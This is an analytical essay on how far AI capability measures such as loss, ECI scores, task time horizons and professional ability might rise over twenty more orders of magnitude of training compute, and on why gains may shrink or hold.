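Measured by loss, AI training is almost finished, but ability can keep growing as the remaining reducible loss runs out. The floor depends on how unpredictable people's writing is, and has little to do with how hard problems can be. Small differences in loss per token also add up over a long text, and some of the remaining reducible loss is probably in the places where prediction takes the most understanding, such as the next line of a difficult proof.

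The ECI has no floor or ceiling of this kind, but Globaia explains that its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. A model at 574 would lead one at 174 by twenty times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it would not be 3.3 times as capable. With the lower estimate of 5 points per order, which excludes reasoning and better algorithms, the lead after twenty orders would be only five times that gap.

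A score of 574 would also need tests that could measure it. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the models that took it, so a test can't separate two models that both get every question wrong or both get every question right. To extend the scale by 400 points, people would have to keep writing harder tests and find ways to check the answers.

Leading models can complete tasks that take a skilled person about 27 hours, and this time horizon has recently grown 27-fold for each order of magnitude of training compute. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach four months of work after one more order of magnitude, ten years after two and 270 years after three, at 2,000 working hours a year. After nine, it would be 2×10^14 hours, longer than the 1.2×10^14 hours since the Big Bang.

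No person can do a task that long, so nobody could measure it. The time horizon is useful because, as Fithian notes, it ties AI ability to an outside scale, the time people take. But one person can spend at most a career on a task. Anything longer needs many people, and its total hours then reflect the amount of work as well as the difficulty. Copying a million documents takes a million times as long as copying one, but isn't a million times harder. By this calculation, the measure will probably stop making sense within about three orders of magnitude of compute, even if AI keeps improving.

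Extrapolating over twenty orders of magnitude also magnifies any error in the estimated gain per order. The error is multiplied by 20 on a measure that adds, such as the ECI, and raised to the twentieth power on one that multiplies, such as the time horizon. A threefold gain per order, the lowest estimate for time horizons, would lead to a horizon of 9×10^10 hours, while a 27-fold gain would lead to 10^30 hours.

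Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures AI progress against the spread of ability among people in a profession. It guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute, used well, improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations and also allows three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. The guess is based partly on exam scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school test and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Redwood Research says the estimate has "huge error bars".

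Twenty orders of magnitude at that rate would add up to 24 standard deviations. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^127 would be 24 above it. Redwood Research expects human variation to end at around seven to nine standard deviations, beyond which the scale would not describe any possible person.

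One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so Redwood Research's figure equals 18 points per order, far below the 50 in the LessWrong post. The post gets its figure by equating two ranges. AI models typically go from answering 10% of a test correctly to 90% over about one order of effective compute, and a person's chance of answering a particular IQ question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. But, as a commenter objected, test designers choose how widely to spread the difficulty of their questions, so the range for AI depends partly on that choice. The post also cites models' scores on unpublished IQ questions, which rose 15 to 20 points a year. At roughly one order of effective compute a year, that agrees with Redwood Research's figure. The post treats it as a lower bound because models are much better at some kinds of question than others.

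The next table includes a column for nine orders of magnitude because that is about the most extra compute a single training run could use with methods like today's.

| Measure | Gain per order | After 9 orders | After 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 30% lower | 25 times smaller | 1,260 times smaller |
| ECI, latest trend | 20 points | 180 points | 400 points |
| ECI, without reasoning or better algorithms | 5 points | 45 points | 100 points |
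| Time horizon, latest trend | 27-fold | 2×10^14 hours | 10^30 hours |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 with fixed algorithms | 3-fold | 5×10^5 hours | 9×10^10 hours |
| Professional ability, Redwood Research | 1.2 standard deviations | 11 | 24 |
| IQ, LessWrong post | 50 points | 450 points | 1,000 points |

### The record since 1950

AI training compute has already grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's database covers over 3,700 models, from 1950 to the present. The mathematician Claude Shannon built Theseus, one of the earliest learning machines, in 1950. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) describes it as a small wooden mouse with metal whiskers that learned its way through a maze.

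The maze had 25 squares, and telephone relays stored one direction for each, so learning it took a few dozen operations. The reference run used 10^27 floating-point operations, an increase of more than 25 orders of magnitude. The relay operations were not floating-point, but that hardly matters when the gap is this large.

Growth rates give a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) finds that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010. Over the 60 years to 2010, that is 36 doublings, or 11 orders of magnitude. Compute then grew by ten more orders by early 2022 and has grown by about three more orders since, for a total of 24.

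About half of those orders came before 2010, and they produced very little general ability. The systems of 2010 could read handwritten digits, filter spam and translate roughly, but each needed its own design and data. In 2023 GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, according to Fithian. The time horizon then grew 400-fold, to about 27 hours, over the 1.7 orders between GPT-4 and the reference run. Nearly all the measured progress on long tasks therefore came at the end of the record.

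Extending the present trend backwards shows that it is recent. A program trained with 10^7 FLOP used twenty orders of magnitude less compute than the reference run. If each order multiplied the time horizon by 27, that program's horizon would have been 2×10^-24 seconds, less than light takes to cross a proton. Early programs did better than that. But the trend also does not predict that a dozen orders would pass before AI could do much of general use. Someone in 1980 who measured the gain per order on any broad test of ability would have found almost none, and projecting that forward would have missed the progress that followed.

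Narrower tasks improved more evenly. Thompson and colleagues trace chess programs back to Alan Turing, whose algorithm someone had to work out by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move. The first program to play full games on a computer appeared in 1957. Ten years later, another managed one draw and four losses against an amateur. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power that chess programs used grew by eight orders, and they went from novices to far above any human player. Go programs took longer. The machine that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had needed for chess, so an investor who judged computing power by Go results would have waited almost four orders longer for a success. (These figures are for the power used in play, not for training.)

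Methods and data were also of limited use without enough compute, and vice versa. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the essential ideas behind language models existed by the middle of the twentieth century, before anyone had the hardware or text to use them. In 1988, IBM built a statistical translation system from Canadian parliamentary records, and two years later Jeffrey Elman proposed using a neural network to predict the next word. Part of the gain that appears to come from compute therefore comes from old ideas that became affordable to use.

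The next twenty orders of magnitude may differ in at least two ways. First, there may be fewer good ideas that need only more hardware to work, although nobody can count them in advance. Second, for the past decade models have learned from a huge stock of human writing, which already contained the results of centuries of work. The LessWrong post points out that catching up with people is easier than going beyond them. By the usual rule, training data has to grow with the square root of compute, so twenty orders of magnitude more compute would need ten orders of magnitude more data, and much of it would have to be better than anything people have written.

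### Why gains may shrink

Some tasks have a best possible result, such as zero error in a forecast. In three-day temperature forecasts, each tenfold increase in computing power has reduced the error by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the error in 2017 was 3.0°F. If the gain stayed constant, the error would reach zero after nine more orders of magnitude and an impossible −3.7°F after twenty.

Chess has a less obvious ceiling. At 242 rating points per order, twenty orders would add 4,840 points. But most experts believe that a perfectly played game ends in a draw. Suppose a program draws 99 of every 100 games against a perfect opponent and loses one. It scores 49.5%, and by the standard rating formula it is:

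400 × log₁₀(0.505 / 0.495) ≈ 3.5 points

below perfection. No amount of compute could gain it more than that against this opponent.

The AI researcher François Chollet believes that intelligence has such a limit. In remarks quoted by Asia Times, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum, and compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Similarly, a motor that is 90% efficient can improve by at most 11%. Chollet accepts that people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed. His view contradicts the premise that human ability is far from the best possible, but nobody has measured how close to the optimum people are. A skeptical LessWrong post, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, also contradicts that premise without measurements. It presents a steep fall in returns just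 beyond the human level as a default intuition.

Chaos limits prediction even where no one has reached a perfect score. Small errors in a weather model grow until they spoil the forecast, and errors in small features grow fastest. In the usual theory of turbulence, a swirl of air half as wide changes in about 63% of the time. Suppose that observing the air every 10 kilometers instead of every 20 adds one day to a useful forecast. Halving the distance again then adds 0.63 days, and the next halving 0.4. However fine the detail becomes, the total gain is:

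1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) = 2.7 days

Computing power alone wouldn't achieve even this, because a model also needs measurements at the same level of detail.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, applies this point to the world in general. It argues that even an AI a thousand times smarter than people couldn't predict a complex system far ahead. Its three-day limit for weather is too short, since forecasts that far ahead are now quite accurate. But the principle holds for chaotic systems, so greater intelligence would often bring little extra foresight.

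Other problems grow exponentially harder with size. Thompson and colleagues count 400 positions that one move by each player can lead to in chess, and more than 130,000 in Go. Searching exhaustively one full turn further therefore takes 2.6 orders of magnitude more compute in chess and 5.1 in Go. Twenty orders of magnitude would extend an exhaustive search by fewer than eight turns in chess and fewer than four in Go.

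The actual record is better than this suggests, because exponential difficulty limits AI only where a problem has no structure to exploit. Go ratings rose by 246 points per order of magnitude of compute, nearly the same as chess ratings, even though searching ahead takes much more compute in Go. Programs improved by learning to judge positions and ignore bad moves. Protein folding is a more extreme case, since a medium-sized protein might have 10^300 possible shapes. Twenty orders of magnitude more compute would make no useful difference to an exhaustive search, yet AlphaFold predicts many structures well by learning from known ones.

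Some knowledge comes only from experiments. Suppose a new drug takes two years of analysis and eight years of laboratory work and trials. If ten times more compute makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2. The next tenfold increase saves about two months, and the one after that about a week.

More compute alone never brings the total below eight years. AI might also shorten those eight years by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them, though the reduction probably varies a great deal between fields.

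This is the main argument of the Effective Altruism Forum essay. It suggests that a person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in the rainforest would be very good at identifying plants but wouldn't discover quantum physics. It predicts that AI will level off near the ability of an extremely intelligent person who has absorbed all human knowledge. A commenter agreed that growth would level off, but far above the human level, because people learn from much less data than AI does and neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second. The essay also predicts that progress will slow once models have used most of the available text, but Epoch AI reports that the leading ECI score has kept rising steadily so far.

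### Why gains may hold or grow

Ability can keep growing even if every task has a ceiling, because new tasks become possible as old ones reach their limits. In a hypothetical series of tests, each needs ten times as much compute as the last, and a model's success rate on each rises along an S-shaped curve, from 10% to 90% as compute grows tenfold. A model that scores 50% on the tenth test scores about 99% on the ninth and 1% on the eleventh. With ten times as much compute, it scores 50% on the eleventh. Each order of magnitude of compute therefore adds one more test passed, for as long as there are harder tests.

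The value of those tests is a separate question. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author expects a wide and fairly smooth range of difficulty, with many easy successes whenever a new level first comes within reach. The value of each new level is much harder to predict. Epoch AI similarly complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that researchers have studied how capable AI might become far more than how hard particular technologies are to build.

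Some direct evidence suggests that gains stay constant over a few orders of magnitude. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so they differed mainly in compute. Time horizons followed a power law in training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, after allowing for differences between families and tests.

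The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less text per parameter. Adjusting for that raised the figure to 95%. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families and they estimated most of the time horizons from other tests.

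Gains can even grow when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that any mistake ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is:

steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, this gives 69 steps. If each order of magnitude of compute reduces the error rate by 30%, the first adds 30 steps and the twentieth adds 26,000, for a total of about 87,000. Accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.999%, so on a short test progress would appear to have stopped.

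Sinha and colleagues also tested this. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. The simple formula was too optimistic because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for the next best model.

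AI that improves AI could also raise the gain per order. Suppose each order of research effort improves algorithms by k orders. If AI does the research, effort grows with effective compute, which includes the better algorithms themselves. Adding c orders of physical compute then brings a algorithmic orders, where:

a = k × (c + a), so c + a = c / (1 − k)

Each order of magnitude of physical compute brings 1.25 orders of effective compute if k = 0.2, 2 if k = 0.5, and 5 if k = 0.8. If k reaches 1, the formula has no finite answer, and progress no longer depends on more hardware. The gain per order stays constant if k does, and rises only if k rises, for example because AI takes over research that people used to do. As algorithms approach the best possible, k must fall towards zero.

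Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. In their model, this rules out runaway progress and makes the growth rate of time horizons proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other. Since then, time horizons have grown faster than before, while the largest public training runs have grown more slowly. This counts against a fixed ratio between the two growth rates, though total research compute has grown faster than individual runs.

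Redwood Research expects much more from automation, with a median guess that AI would gain about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after it fully automated AI research. That is equivalent to about seven standard deviations of professional ability. But Redwood also considers it plausible that returns fall sharply just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of them falling within it.

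### If each order buys a little less

Suppose each order brings 10% less than the one before. If the first gain is g, the total after n orders is:

g × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10g × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10g. After twenty orders of magnitude, the total is 8.8g. On the ECI, with a first gain of 20 points, twenty orders would add 176 points instead of the 400 that constant gains would add, and unlimited compute would add 200.

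The table gives the total as a multiple of the first gain.

| Each order brings | After 5 orders | After 9 orders | After 20 orders | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more than the last | 6.1 | 13.6 | 57 | no limit |
| The same | 5 | 9 | 20 | no limit |
| 10% less | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 20% less | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 50% less | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

How quickly the gains shrink matters more than whether the formula puts a ceiling on their total. If the second order of magnitude brought half the first gain, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total would have no ceiling. But it would be only 3.6 times the first gain after twenty orders, and would take more than 12,000 orders to reach ten times. If each gain were instead 10% smaller than the one before, the ceiling would be ten times the first gain, or 200 ECI points, which is ten times the distance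 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Existing data are not enough to tell whether the gain per order of magnitude stays constant or shrinks by 10% with each order. Over four orders, the range that Whitfill and colleagues covered, a 10% decline would reduce the gain per order by about a third. Yet a straight line would still explain more than 99% of the variation in perfectly measured results, and their real measurements were much noisier. Over twenty orders, the same decline would cut the total gain by more than half.
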